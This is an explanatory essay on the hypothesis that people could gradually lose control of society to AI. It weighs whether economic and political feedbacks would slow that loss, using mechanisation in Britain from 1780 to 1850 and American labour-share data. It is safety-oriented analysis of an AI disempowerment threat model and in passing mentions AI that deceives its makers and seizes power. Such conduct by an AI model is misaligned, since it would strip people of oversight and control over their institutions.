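# Would market and political feedbacks slow gradual human disempowerment?

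## Gradual disempowerment and what it would take to slow it

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about how people could lose control of their societies to artificial intelligence (AI) without any AI system seizing it. Companies, governments and individuals would hand work and decisions to AI one piece at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost, and each handover would reduce human influence over the economy, culture and the state. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the standard statement of the idea and first circulated in January 2025. Earlier work on AI catastrophe had mostly dealt with deliberate misuse, such as new bioweapons, or with a system that deceives its makers and then abruptly seizes power. General news outlets have since covered the gradual version, for instance CBS News in *The AI doom scenario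 you've never heard of* (October 2026).

Accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume that technological progress, including in AI, will continue uninterrupted, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in its critique of them. But displacement could create slowing feedbacks, in which AI displaces people and that displacement reduces the pace at which AI displaces more of them. For example, people without wages buy less, and people who fear for their jobs may vote accordingly.

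Even a delay could be worth having. Raymond Douglas, one of the co-authors, made this point in the discussion under his *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. He expects a period in which AI outperforms an unaided person but a person working with AI does better still, and he thinks this period is a crucial window for useful work. A commenter objected that full automation would then just come a bit later. Douglas agreed that it probably comes eventually, but he still wanted the longer window.

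### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies and states serve people. One reason is explicit control, since voters can remove a government and customers can stop buying from a company. The other is dependence, which protects people without anyone having to design it. A company needs staff, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both do badly if the people they rely on are starving or in revolt.

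Displacement removes this dependence. Once software does the clerks' work, the company no longer has a production reason to care how they live. Explicit control then weakens too. A person without a wage has less to spend, so their choices as a customer count for less. People can still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on AI profits to have little reason to heed its voters, and they expect AI to give states far more influence over what citizens believe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible end point where people keep their formal authority but no longer have effective influence.

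People could start losing influence well before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster or cheaper, and the assistant's values shape what they produce, human influence falls without a change in employment figures.

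Competition is the main reason Kulveit and colleagues give for why firms would replace people with AI. A firm that keeps people in jobs AI does more cheaply loses business to firms that don't, so a manager's reluctance mostly affects which firms survive. AI is also easier to scale, because a human expert takes years to train, while a copy of a trained system needs only the computing capacity to run it. Employers of people face minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules that have few counterparts for AI. Even before AI can do a profession's work, students and employers who expect it to take over may stop investing in human skill there, which makes the takeover more likely. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economist Roger Myerson (2026), adds that employees with new skills can demand higher pay, so a firm may prefer to spend its money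 on improving its machines.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, argues that people would notice disempowerment and act against it. A slow process gives people time to understand it, they could use AI to help, and the more people it threatens, the stronger the incentive to fix it. Kulveit and colleagues counter that pressure in one part of society affects the others. If voters want the state to protect jobs, for example, the firms that profit from automation have growing means to lobby that state and shape public opinion, and each success brings in more money for the next attempt. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would organise faster than their ability to organise decays. That is hard to settle in the abstract, which is a reason to look at cases.

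### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer while they control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct 95 of the economy's 100 units of output today, and 500 of its 5,000 units after decades of AI-driven growth. They would be about five times as well off, but their share of control would have fallen from 95% to 10%. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure basic needs such as food and shelter.

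Douglas lists the common objection that the economy will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. That is true in the example just given, but the relative loss still happens. The objection has more force against absolute disempowerment, provided that growth makes necessities cheap. Anton Leicht's essay on full automation, *AI & Jobs*, accepts this in principle but doubts it in practice. A medieval peasant's standard of living would cost very little today, but nobody can buy it, because the goods on sale have changed and some prices stay high however productive the rest of the economy becomes. Kulveit and colleagues also stress that human flourishing takes resources that are substantial on a global scale, which is part of why they think permanent disempowerment could end in extinction.

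People also disagree about who would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if developers solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), power is more likely to end up with a few capital owners, executives and officials than to be lost by everyone. It explicitly guesses that the disempowerment of literally everyone despite solved alignment is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Whether a few people keep power makes little practical difference to most people, who would lose their influence either way.

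### Where leverage comes from

Leverage is the ability to influence outcomes because others need something one has. Ordinary people get it from work, spending, ownership and political power.

Work is most people's primary bargaining chip, according to TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, which traces higher wages and the 40-hour week to the economy's dependence on workers. A rough gauge of this leverage is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and land. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which covers only part of the economy, gives a preliminary labour share of 52.9 percent for American business outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But income is an imperfect guide to leverage, because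 a small group of workers whom nobody can replace may earn a tiny part of national income and still be able to stop a port.

Spending gives leverage because firms need customers. When income moves from workers to owners, the change in spending depends on each group's marginal propensity to consume, the fraction of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 40. If $10 billion moves from wages to profits, workers cut their spending by $9 billion and owners raise theirs by $4 billion, so consumption falls by $5 billion even though total income has not changed yet. Unless investment, government purchases or net exports fill the gap, aggregate demand (total spending in the economy) falls too.

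Leicht points out that welfare payments give recipients almost no leverage as consumers, because the state could stop paying them and stop collecting the taxes that fund them. Total consumption would stay roughly the same, but other people would do the consuming.

Shares, houses and savings bring in income that does not depend on a job. Critics of the thesis rely on the expectation that people will still own this capital, but ownership is unequal. Trammell and Ho (*Controlling the capital after AGI*, 2026) warn that people with little savings during the transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) could be unable to support themselves afterwards.

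Political power means votes and, behind them, protest and the threat of revolt. Leicht notes that autonomous weapons already shift the balance of force from the many toward the few. Myerson worries about the middle class. In the twentieth century a growing share of people found jobs processing information for large organisations, which he thinks may have helped democracy spread. He now sees those jobs as the most exposed to AI.

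The four sources of leverage overlap considerably. Most households pay for what they buy with wages, and most of their savings came from wages. Strikes work only when the strikers' labor is needed. Someone who permanently loses a job therefore loses more than one kind of leverage, and their vote may last longest.

Optimists who doubt that leverage keeps institutions decent can point to centuries of growing welfare and charity. Leicht concedes that this trend continued even as smaller, more technical militaries made the threat of violence from ordinary people less important. But he thinks institutions would keep working out of habit for some time after full automation and then deteriorate, because the few people who still mattered would stop identifying with everyone else. By then, the people who lost out would have no way to force a repair. He cites the American cuts to foreign aid as evidence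 that a cheap, useful programme can lose its funding when its recipients have no leverage. The example is fair but limited, because those recipients were mostly foreigners without a vote, and a government may well treat its own citizens better.

### What might slow the process

There are five main candidates for a slowing feedback:

- Workers who lose their wages buy less, and firms with weaker sales may have less money and less reason to invest in AI.
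- Tasks that resist automation become a bigger part of total cost as everything else gets cheaper (the Baumol effect), and where such a task is a weak link, one that limits total output however much is produced of the others, people who can do it stay valuable.
- Displaced workers accept lower pay, which makes them cheaper relative to AI, so each further replacement saves a firm less.
- New tasks appear in which people have an advantage, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.
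- Voters, unions and professions push for rules that keep people in their jobs or hold AI back.

Several of these depend on how easily AI can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. In the simplest case, AI work and human work are the only two inputs. If AI work becomes half as expensive relative to human work and the elasticity is 2, firms quadruple the ratio of AI work to human work, and their spending on AI doubles relative to their wage bill. If the elasticity is 0.5, they raise the ratio by only about 40 percent, and spending on AI falls by about 30 percent relative to wages. Cheaper AI therefore lowers the labour share when the elasticity is above one, meaning the inputs are substitutes, and raises it when the elasticity is below one, meaning they are complements.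 Myerson observes that motors replaced muscles and electric communication made human brains more useful, but he expects AI to be a substitute for human intelligence in general.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation and consumer demand, acknowledges that new tasks and occupations have largely offset past displacement of workers. That history gives some reason for hope, but whether they will do so again is an open question.

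### Three questions for every case

A feedback can be real and powerful and still do nothing for human influence. Three questions help to tell:

1. What does it slow: AI adoption, the growth of output, or the loss of leverage?
2. Does it act before leverage is gone?
3. Does its strength depend on the leverage that people are losing?

Economic growth can slow without slowing disempowerment. Suppose a company pays 100 clerks $60,000 a year each and can buy software that does one clerk's work for $20,000. A recession cuts its sales by a tenth, so it now needs only 90 clerks' worth of work. Replacing each of the 90 still saves $40,000, and the company needs the savings more because its revenue has fallen. Output falls and the clerks lose their income, but automation continues. *The AI Layoff Trap* contains a formal version of this, in which layoffs reduce every firm's revenue but each firm keeps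 automating.

A slump could also slow AI in other ways. For example, investors might stop paying for data centres, or the clerks' pay might fall so far that the software was no longer worth buying. But pay would have to fall by about two-thirds for that to happen, so the clerks would lose most of their income even if AI adoption stalled.

The timing of feedbacks matters because some losses are reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. A feedback that arrives while people can still strike, vote and buy might let them change the rules, but a later one might only make an existing arrangement more stable. Leicht's picture of institutions that coast on habit is a problem because it implies that the warning signs come late. Douglas similarly thinks red tape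 against gradual disempowerment is crucial in the short term and basically doomed in the long term.

Feedbacks that look equally strong can differ in whether they depend on people keeping their economic or political power. A strike against automation works only while the employer still needs the strikers, so each successful round of automation weakens the next strike. A boycott works only if customers have money of their own. A shortage of computer chips, by contrast, would hold back AI adoption even if nobody had a job or a vote, and it would last until someone built more chips.

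## Britain, 1780 to 1850: mechanisation, wages and machine-breaking

Britain was the first country to mechanise on a large scale, and several of the feedbacks that might slow disempowerment were at work there. Displaced workers took lower pay, which made some employers slower to buy machines. Workers petitioned, struck and rioted. New kinds of work appeared, and wages eventually rose along with output. But it took about half a century for wages to do so, and how reassuring their rise is depends on what caused it.

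### Output, wages and profits

The best-known account of the period is by the economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*. The name comes from Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen thinks Engels was roughly right about the decades before he wrote. From 1780 to 1840 output per worker rose by 46 percent, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. The gap opened mainly between 1800 and 1830:

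| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Owners of capital got most of the difference. The gross profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Capital's share of national income rose from 20 percent to over 40. Some of that gain came from landowners' share, but labour's share also fell, from about 60 percent to about 50.

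Allen's explanation is that Britain was short of capital. In his model, an invention that makes workers more productive has the same effect as adding workers, so there is less capital per unit of effective labour. Employers could do little to economise on capital, because a new job in a growing town needed tools, a house and a share of the streets and drains, whatever these cost. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2 in 1810, which means the economy used them in nearly fixed proportions. Scarcity therefore raised the return on capital and, because the elasticity was below one, also raised capital's share of income.

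The same shift in income eventually ended the pause. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so profits and rents funded investment. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6 percent of their income and landowners 13.8 percent. At these rates, total saving would be a little under 7 percent of national income when profits and rents were each 20 percent of it, and just over 9 percent when profits were 40 percent and rents 10. Actual investment rose somewhat more, from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s. By mid-century the capital stock was growing as fast as effective labour, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

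Allen fitted the model only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, so getting the timing in between about right counts in its favour. When he ran it without faster productivity growth, inequality didn't rise. Wages kept up with output and the pause disappeared when he removed population growth instead, since the country no longer had to house and equip so many new workers. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so population growth can't be the whole explanation.

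Other economic historians dispute the figures. Allen takes his wages mainly from Charles Feinstein and his output from Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley. Gregory Clark built a new price index and estimate of national income, which together give faster wage growth and slower output growth, and he concluded that workers were the main winners. Allen replies that Clark's own wage series also contains a pause, and that the model fits it almost as well, with a smaller shift against labour. Clark's conclusion also depends on national income in 1801 having been much higher than earlier scholars thought. He infers this from rents on new leases, but Allen points out that during inflation new leases cost more than the average lease.

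Crafts agrees that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but he finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true if the things workers bought became more expensive relative to the things they made. If the price of bread rises and the price of cloth doesn't, a mill hand's wage can be worth more cloth than before but buy no more bread. Crafts concludes that the period is a poor historical example of labour-saving technology badly hurting labour's share. Allen's own estimate in current prices also shows a fairly mild fall, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. Living standards probably did stagnate for decades while output grew, but it is much less certain how far income moved from workers to owners.

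### The handloom weavers

National averages don't show what happened to particular trades. In the cotton industry, spinning raw cotton into yarn was mechanised before weaving the yarn into cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. Spinners rioted in 1779 but then largely stopped rioting, because cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, people could do it at home, and a loom cost little. Thousands joined the trade, many of them former spinners, and weavers did very well from about 1780 to 1800.

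Between 1806 and 1820, handloom weavers' real wages fell by more than half. Acemoglu and Johnson connect the collapse with the spread of power looms in the 1810s. But an older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, describes a great strike by weavers in 1813 and says machinery couldn't have caused the distress behind it, because the power loom was still in its infancy. If that is right, the early fall in pay had more to do with overcrowding in the trade and the weavers' lack of any legal way to bargain, and the power loom then kept pay from recovering.

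According to the same history, hand weavers' pay had fallen so low that it held back the power loom. This is the wage feedback from the list of candidates. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a power loom produces a piece of cloth for 4 shillings, including the machine and the person who minds it. A hand weaver who charges 5 shillings loses the order, but if he cuts his price to 3, he keeps it and the manufacturer has no reason to buy the loom. If an improved loom then lowers the cost to 2 shillings, the weaver has to cut his price again. He can keep working as long as he can keep cutting his price, but his income falls each time.

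The feedback did delay the weavers' displacement. According to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*, the number of handloom weavers in east Lancashire peaked only in the mid-1820s, at about 60,000 in a population of 150,000. Their real wages had halved well before then. Around 1840 an official inquiring into the trade was still surprised by how many hand-looms were in use. Some of these weavers made cloth in small quantities or in patterns that changed quickly with fashion, which people at the time doubted a machine would ever manage. Others made the cheapest goods, where pay was lowest. The local history site Cottontown reports that manufacturers with power looms often kept hand weavers on too, and laid them off first when trade was bad. This let manufacturers meet demand in a boom without buying machines that would stand idle in a slump.

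Low pay couldn't save handloom weaving, because power looms could keep getting cheaper, while weavers needed enough to live on. At the start of the century a weaver might earn up to 23 shillings a week. By 1826 weavers earned 5 to 8 shillings, some families were working 16 hours a day, and the price of bread and cheese had doubled. Yet employment in the trade was high in 1825, which is a good reason not to use employment as the only measure of whether people are losing leverage.

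In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he retracted this in a new chapter of his *Principles*, and wrote in a letter that nobody would want to hire workers if machines could do everything workers did. Acemoglu and Johnson think he was probably influenced by the weavers' distress, which he heard about as a member of Parliament.

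### Breaking machines

The weavers also tried legal routes. They petitioned for a minimum wage and appealed to mill owners, with little success. Striking was riskier because organising a strike was a crime, and the authorities jailed strikers in 1813.

Others had already turned to sabotage. The Luddites, who signed their threats in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd, began in 1811 among the stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire. Most of the frames they smashed were of a very old design. They objected to employers who used these frames to make shoddy goods and paid low rates. In 1812 the movement spread to Yorkshire, where skilled cloth finishers attacked machines that did their work, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked mills with power looms. The government stationed about 12,000 troops in the affected counties, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities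 hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Attacks continued on and off until 1816. Some stocking-makers won better rates for a while, but the Yorkshire finishers lost their trade within a generation.

In April 1826, during a depression, weavers in east Lancashire spent four days destroying power looms. They aimed to damage no other property and hurt nobody. The Open University account describes the attacks as a plea for help to a government that had ignored every earlier plea. Lord Liverpool's ministers still declined to pay for relief, arguing that it would only encourage employers to cut wages further.

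The largest wave of unrest came from farm workers. In the Swing riots, named after the imaginary Captain Swing, labourers burned barns and haystacks, demanded money and broke threshing machines. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a labourer's winter income when done by hand. A horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. The riots started in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties before the army put them down. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the government carried out only a small fraction.

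Bad harvests, shrinking access to common land and strained poor relief also made 1830 a hard year, so the machines might have been just a convenient target. To test this, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and agricultural surveys to locate threshing machines across 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one or more.

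That comparison could still mislead if, for example, farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. So Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers tended not to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil therefore had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to labourers' anger. They had been no more or less riotous than other parishes before 1830, but in 1830 they had clearly fewer riots. This is good evidence that the machines themselves caused unrest.

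The size of the effect is less certain. A direct comparison gives less than 0.4 extra riots per machine, while the soil method gives more than six. Much of that gap probably comes from missing records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had any record of a machine being advertised. If the records include about one machine in nine everywhere, the larger estimate falls to around 0.7 riots per machine, which is more plausible.

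Labourers rioted less if they could leave. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land, so a family might still keep a cow. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive because the soil method doesn't work in the smaller samples. If the pattern is real, displacement that hits every occupation at once should provoke more anger than displacement in one trade, because workers would have no better jobs to move to.

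Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in their 1969 history of the Swing riots, judged that threshing machines did not come back on the old scale, and they rated Swing the most successful machine-breaking movement of the century. Farmers had little reason to resist giving up the machines. Labour was cheap, the gain from a machine was modest, and farmers paid the local tax that supported unemployed labourers through the winter. Caprettini and Voth mention one Oxfordshire farmer who had so many men to employ that he set them digging his fields by spade instead of ploughing. But steam-powered threshing was common by the 1850s. The riots therefore seem to have preserved the labourers' winter work for a decade or two, largely because farmers had to pay for them through either wages or tax.

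### Did the riots help to pass the Reform Act?

Before 1832 at most 3 percent of the English population could vote, and the growing industrial cities other than Liverpool and London had no members of Parliament of their own. The Reform Act of that year moved seats to the cities and gave the vote to more property holders. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson theorise that elites share power when they fear a revolution. Elites could promise higher wages or relief instead, but a wider franchise is harder to take back, and everyone knows they could break such a promise once the unrest ended.

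*Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tests the theory on the election of spring 1831, which was in effect a referendum on the reform bill. For each of 244 English constituencies, it counts the Swing riots within 10 kilometres and measures whether voters moved towards the pro-reform Whigs and Radicals compared with earlier elections. Each extra riot nearby raised the reformers' share of seats by 0.47 percentage points. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no detectable difference, and the riots don't predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of them.

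Reformers won 42.9 percent of English seats in 1830 and 56.6 percent in 1831. By Aidt and Franck's most cautious estimate, the riots alone would have raised the reformers' share to 48.1 percent. They call this about half of the increase, although on those figures it is closer to two-fifths. Because unrest spread along the roads, they also used travel time from the Kent village where the riots began to isolate differences in exposure that had nothing to do with local politics. This method gives larger estimates, by which the riots could account for the whole increase.

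The bill could have failed at several points besides the election. A few weeks earlier, it had passed a vote in the Commons by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, found that unrest in towns had some influence on how members voted that day, while rural unrest had none. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform mattered too. In May 1832, when the Lords were blocking the bill, the unrest that preceded the king's decision to back the government was again in the industrial towns. Swing probably helped reform by frightening country voters, but it did not carry the bill through Parliament.

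The rioters gained little from the Act, which roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 percent of the population, but left farm labourers without a vote. The Whigs who extended the franchise had also sent in the troops. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters may have seen limited reform as a way to separate radical leaders from the poor. Unrest led to a concession, but it went to people with property, whose support the government wanted.

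### Why wages recovered

After 1840 real wages grew strongly, and by about 1900 labour's share was back at its late eighteenth-century level. This was too late for many who had lost out. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who note that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

Allen attributes the turning point in wages mainly to capital growth. He accepts that cheap American grain and the chance to emigrate also raised wages, but his model reproduces the turning point without them. The model also leaves out unions and voting rights, but this is weak evidence that they didn't matter, because it assumes that employers pay workers whatever an additional worker adds to output, so bargaining can't affect wages. Allen has shown that capital growth could have been enough to produce the turning point,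 but bargaining or political power may still have affected how much of the gain workers received.

Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks. They point out that automation can raise output per worker while reducing what one more worker is worth to an employer, which is what wages depend on. New tasks that need people restore demand for labour. These became important with the railways in the 1830s and widespread only after about 1850, which fits the timing of the recovery. The timing fits Allen's explanation equally well, since a railway is a large piece of capital that also needs drivers, signalmen and clerks. With one country and one turning point, nobody can cleanly separate the two explanations.

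Unions and the vote are weaker explanations of how the recovery began. Parliament lifted the general ban on unions in 1824, but strikers risked prosecution for decades. Working men in the towns mostly had to wait until 1867 for the vote, and farm labourers until 1884. By then real wages had been rising for a generation. Political power more plausibly explains why wages grew faster than output after 1860 and why factories became less dangerous. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers need both technology that raises demand for them and enough power to claim a share of the proceeds.

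### What the recovery needed

The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work* applies this lesson to AI: workers are more likely to benefit if companies use it to create new tasks, but even then they will need political and bargaining power. This advice is sensible while employers still need people, but British workers got much of their bargaining power from being needed, and full automation would take that away.

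Capital growth is the clearest example of a force that raised wages in Britain but might not do so with AI. Machines, houses and railways were close to useless without people, so once Britain had built enough of them, employers had to compete for workers. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, capital growth instead shrinks labour's share of income, though wages could still rise in absolute terms for a time. A data centre full of AI systems that do office work replaces workers, so spending profits on more data centres would not bring back the competition for staff that ended Engels' pause. New tasks have a similar weakness, since they help people only if AI cannot learn them as quickly as people do.

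The state also needed ordinary people as soldiers and taxpayers. The Swing riots overwhelmed local militias, and the government had to rely on soldiers who mostly came from the same class as the rioters. It raised much of its revenue from duties on goods such as beer, tea and sugar, which brought in less when working families couldn't afford them. Riots and poverty would be less of a threat to a government that had autonomous weapons and drew its income from taxing AI companies.

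Some of the recovery would still happen with AI. Cheap imported grain made everyone with an income better off, whether or not the income came from work, and cheap AI-made goods could do the same. High profits would also continue to finance growth. British workers gained from that growth only through wages, because they owned almost nothing, whereas a population with substantial shares in AI companies would gain directly.

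The handloom weavers lost their trade without ever having the vote, and later workers won the vote while employers and the army still depended on them. Most adults in today's democracies, by contrast, already have it, so they could use it to secure an income or a share of ownership before their work loses its value. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a government would keep listening to voters it no longer needed. Nineteenth-century Britain doesn't test this, because its government needed its people throughout.

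## Labour's share of American income since 1947

By 1900 British workers had regained the share of national income they lost during Engels' pause. American workers' share began to fall noticeably around 2000 and still hasn't recovered, although far more of them have jobs now than in 2000. The American statistics are much more detailed than the historical British data, so they offer a better test of whether markets correct for automation.

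### The official figures

The main official series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of American output. Labour's share fell only from 65.8 percent in early 1947 to 62.8 percent at the end of 2000, although machines took over a great deal of factory and office work in that period. The decline then sped up, and the share dropped below 60 percent in 2005 and reached 56 percent in late 2011.

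Labour's share was fairly stable for the rest of the 2010s and fell again after the pandemic, as the New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) describes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a public data page for the same series, shows the share falling year on year in each of the last five quarters, most recently by 1.6 percent, or a little under one percentage point.

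Small movements in these numbers mean little, because statisticians keep revising them. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its preliminary figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 52.9 percent to 52.8. It then revised its data back to 2021, which made the third quarter the low point. Older figures have changed more. The bureau once put the share at 58.4 percent in 2016, but *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the current series as mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. The long decline is much larger than these revisions. On the same chart, the share falls from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent at the start of 2026.

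A broader measure divides the pay and benefits of all employees by the income of the whole economy. It was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 that employees get less than half.

AI cannot have caused most of this fall. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis found that in 2022 labour's share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression (abstract quoted in Jayakumar 2026, *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay*), and ChatGPT only came out at the end of that year. The New York Fed's economists think the fall since the pandemic resembles those around earlier recessions. One of them, Richard Audoly, told S&P Global (2026) that the share seems to be coming down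 in all industries, so a shift towards industries that employ few people can't be the main explanation. Economists also blame older kinds of automation, imports, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable large firms, but they disagree about how much each matters.

### What counts as labour income

Self-employment income is hard to classify. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein asks whether it is wages or profits. A plumber who earns $100,000 from her own business is being paid partly for her work and partly for her van and tools. The broad measure counts none of this as employee pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in their sector, and counts that part as labour income. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third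 of the decline they studied to the way the official series treats the self-employed.

Housing also affects the broad measure, because national income includes the rent that homeowners are assumed to pay themselves. ITIF, a think tank that promotes technology and innovation, calculates that rental income, including this assumed rent, rose 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose 68 percent. Rising rents can therefore push down employees' share of the total without any change in how firms use workers. But labour's share also fell in the business series, which leaves out owner-occupied housing.

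Depreciation is a more serious problem. Suppose a firm produces $100 of output, pays $60 in wages, spends $10 on replacing worn-out equipment and has $30 left for its owners. It then adds computer chips that raise its output by $10 a year but lose $10 of value a year. Labour's share of output falls from 60 percent to about 55 percent, but the owners are no richer. Workers still get two-thirds of the $90 left to spend after depreciation. AI chips lose value quickly, so the AI boom could lower the headline share in this way.

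The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes, makes this case about the whole economy. It calculates that owners of capital get at most 24 cents of each dollar of gross income, even if all the income of partnerships and sole proprietors counts as a return on investment. Much of what remains after employees' pay is depreciation and taxes. The foundation says labour's share is within its historical range once these are excluded.

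So the headline figures probably exaggerate how much workers have lost to owners. Still, corporate profits are also at a record share of income, which depreciation can't explain. Labour's share of income after depreciation is a better guide to who can spend and save. But its share of gross output matters more for workers' leverage at work, because it better reflects how much firms rely on people rather than equipment.

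### When wages rise and the labour share falls

The labour share can fall while pay rises. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that real hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.1 percent. Workers could buy slightly more but got a smaller fraction of what they produced. The labour share fell 1.6 percent, more than the gap between those two figures, because the prices businesses charged rose faster than consumer prices. The pay gain was fragile, since the same comparison one quarter earlier, using data from before the revision, showed real pay falling by 0.1 percent.

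Suppose machines initially earn 40 percent of income and workers 60 percent, with each machine and worker paid what one more would add to output. If the quantity of machines doubles while the number of workers stays the same, the ratio of machine income to labour income is multiplied by 2 raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers.

With an elasticity of 0.5, the power is −1, so the ratio halves from 40:60 to 20:60 and labour's share rises to 75 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, the power is one-third. The ratio rises by a factor of about 1.26, to roughly 50:60, and labour's share falls to about 54 percent. The same model gives the change in total output and in what each side earns:

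| Elasticity | Labour's share after doubling machines | Output | Wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | +25% | +56% | −22% |
| 1 | 60% | +32% | +32% | +32% |
| 1.5 | 54% | +35% | +22% | +54% |

Wages rise in every row. In the last row workers are 22 percent better off, but owners' percentage gain is more than twice as large. This is relative economic disempowerment without any absolute loss.

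The calculation leaves out automation in the strict sense, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, distinguish this from improvements to machines that already do a task. When tasks are complements, automation raises capital's share of income, while better machines lower it because the automated tasks get cheaper and take up less of total spending.

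A hypothetical warehouse pays people $50 to pick the goods for a hundred orders and $50 to pack them. It replaces the packers with a machine that costs $40 per hundred orders, so labour's share of its costs falls from 100 percent to 56 percent ($50 out of $90). Then a better machine does the packing for $10. The pickers still earn $50, now out of $60, so labour's share rises to 83 percent.

In an economy that works like this, labour's share can stay stable for decades while machines take over one task after another, if the existing machines improve fast enough. This may partly explain why the American share changed so little before 2000. Labour's share recovered without any packers being rehired, because the pickers' wages became a larger part of a total bill that had shrunk. It would drop to zero if a machine could do the picking.

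### Why displacement might correct itself

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) presents the best-known theory of a self-correcting labour market. It describes production as a list of tasks, ordered by how good people are at them relative to machines. Machines do the tasks up to some point on the list, people do the rest, and automation moves that point further along the list.

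*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) summarises two effects of automation on the demand for labour. Machines take over people's tasks (the displacement effect), but production gets cheaper, so firms sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Wages can rise or fall depending on which effect is stronger. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls either way, and recovers only when someone invents new tasks for people (reinstatement).

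The correction works through wages, which affect what inventors choose to work on. Suppose clerks earn $30 an hour and a developer could build software to do another of their tasks for $25 an hour. The software saves $5 an hour, and the developer can charge for some of that. If earlier automation has already pushed clerks' pay down to $26, the saving is only $1 and the software may not be worth building. Anyone starting a new service that needs clerks also pays $4 an hour less for each one. Inventors therefore shift from automation towards new work for people. Low pay has a larger effect here than it did for the handloom weavers, where it only delayed the purchase of a machine that already existed.

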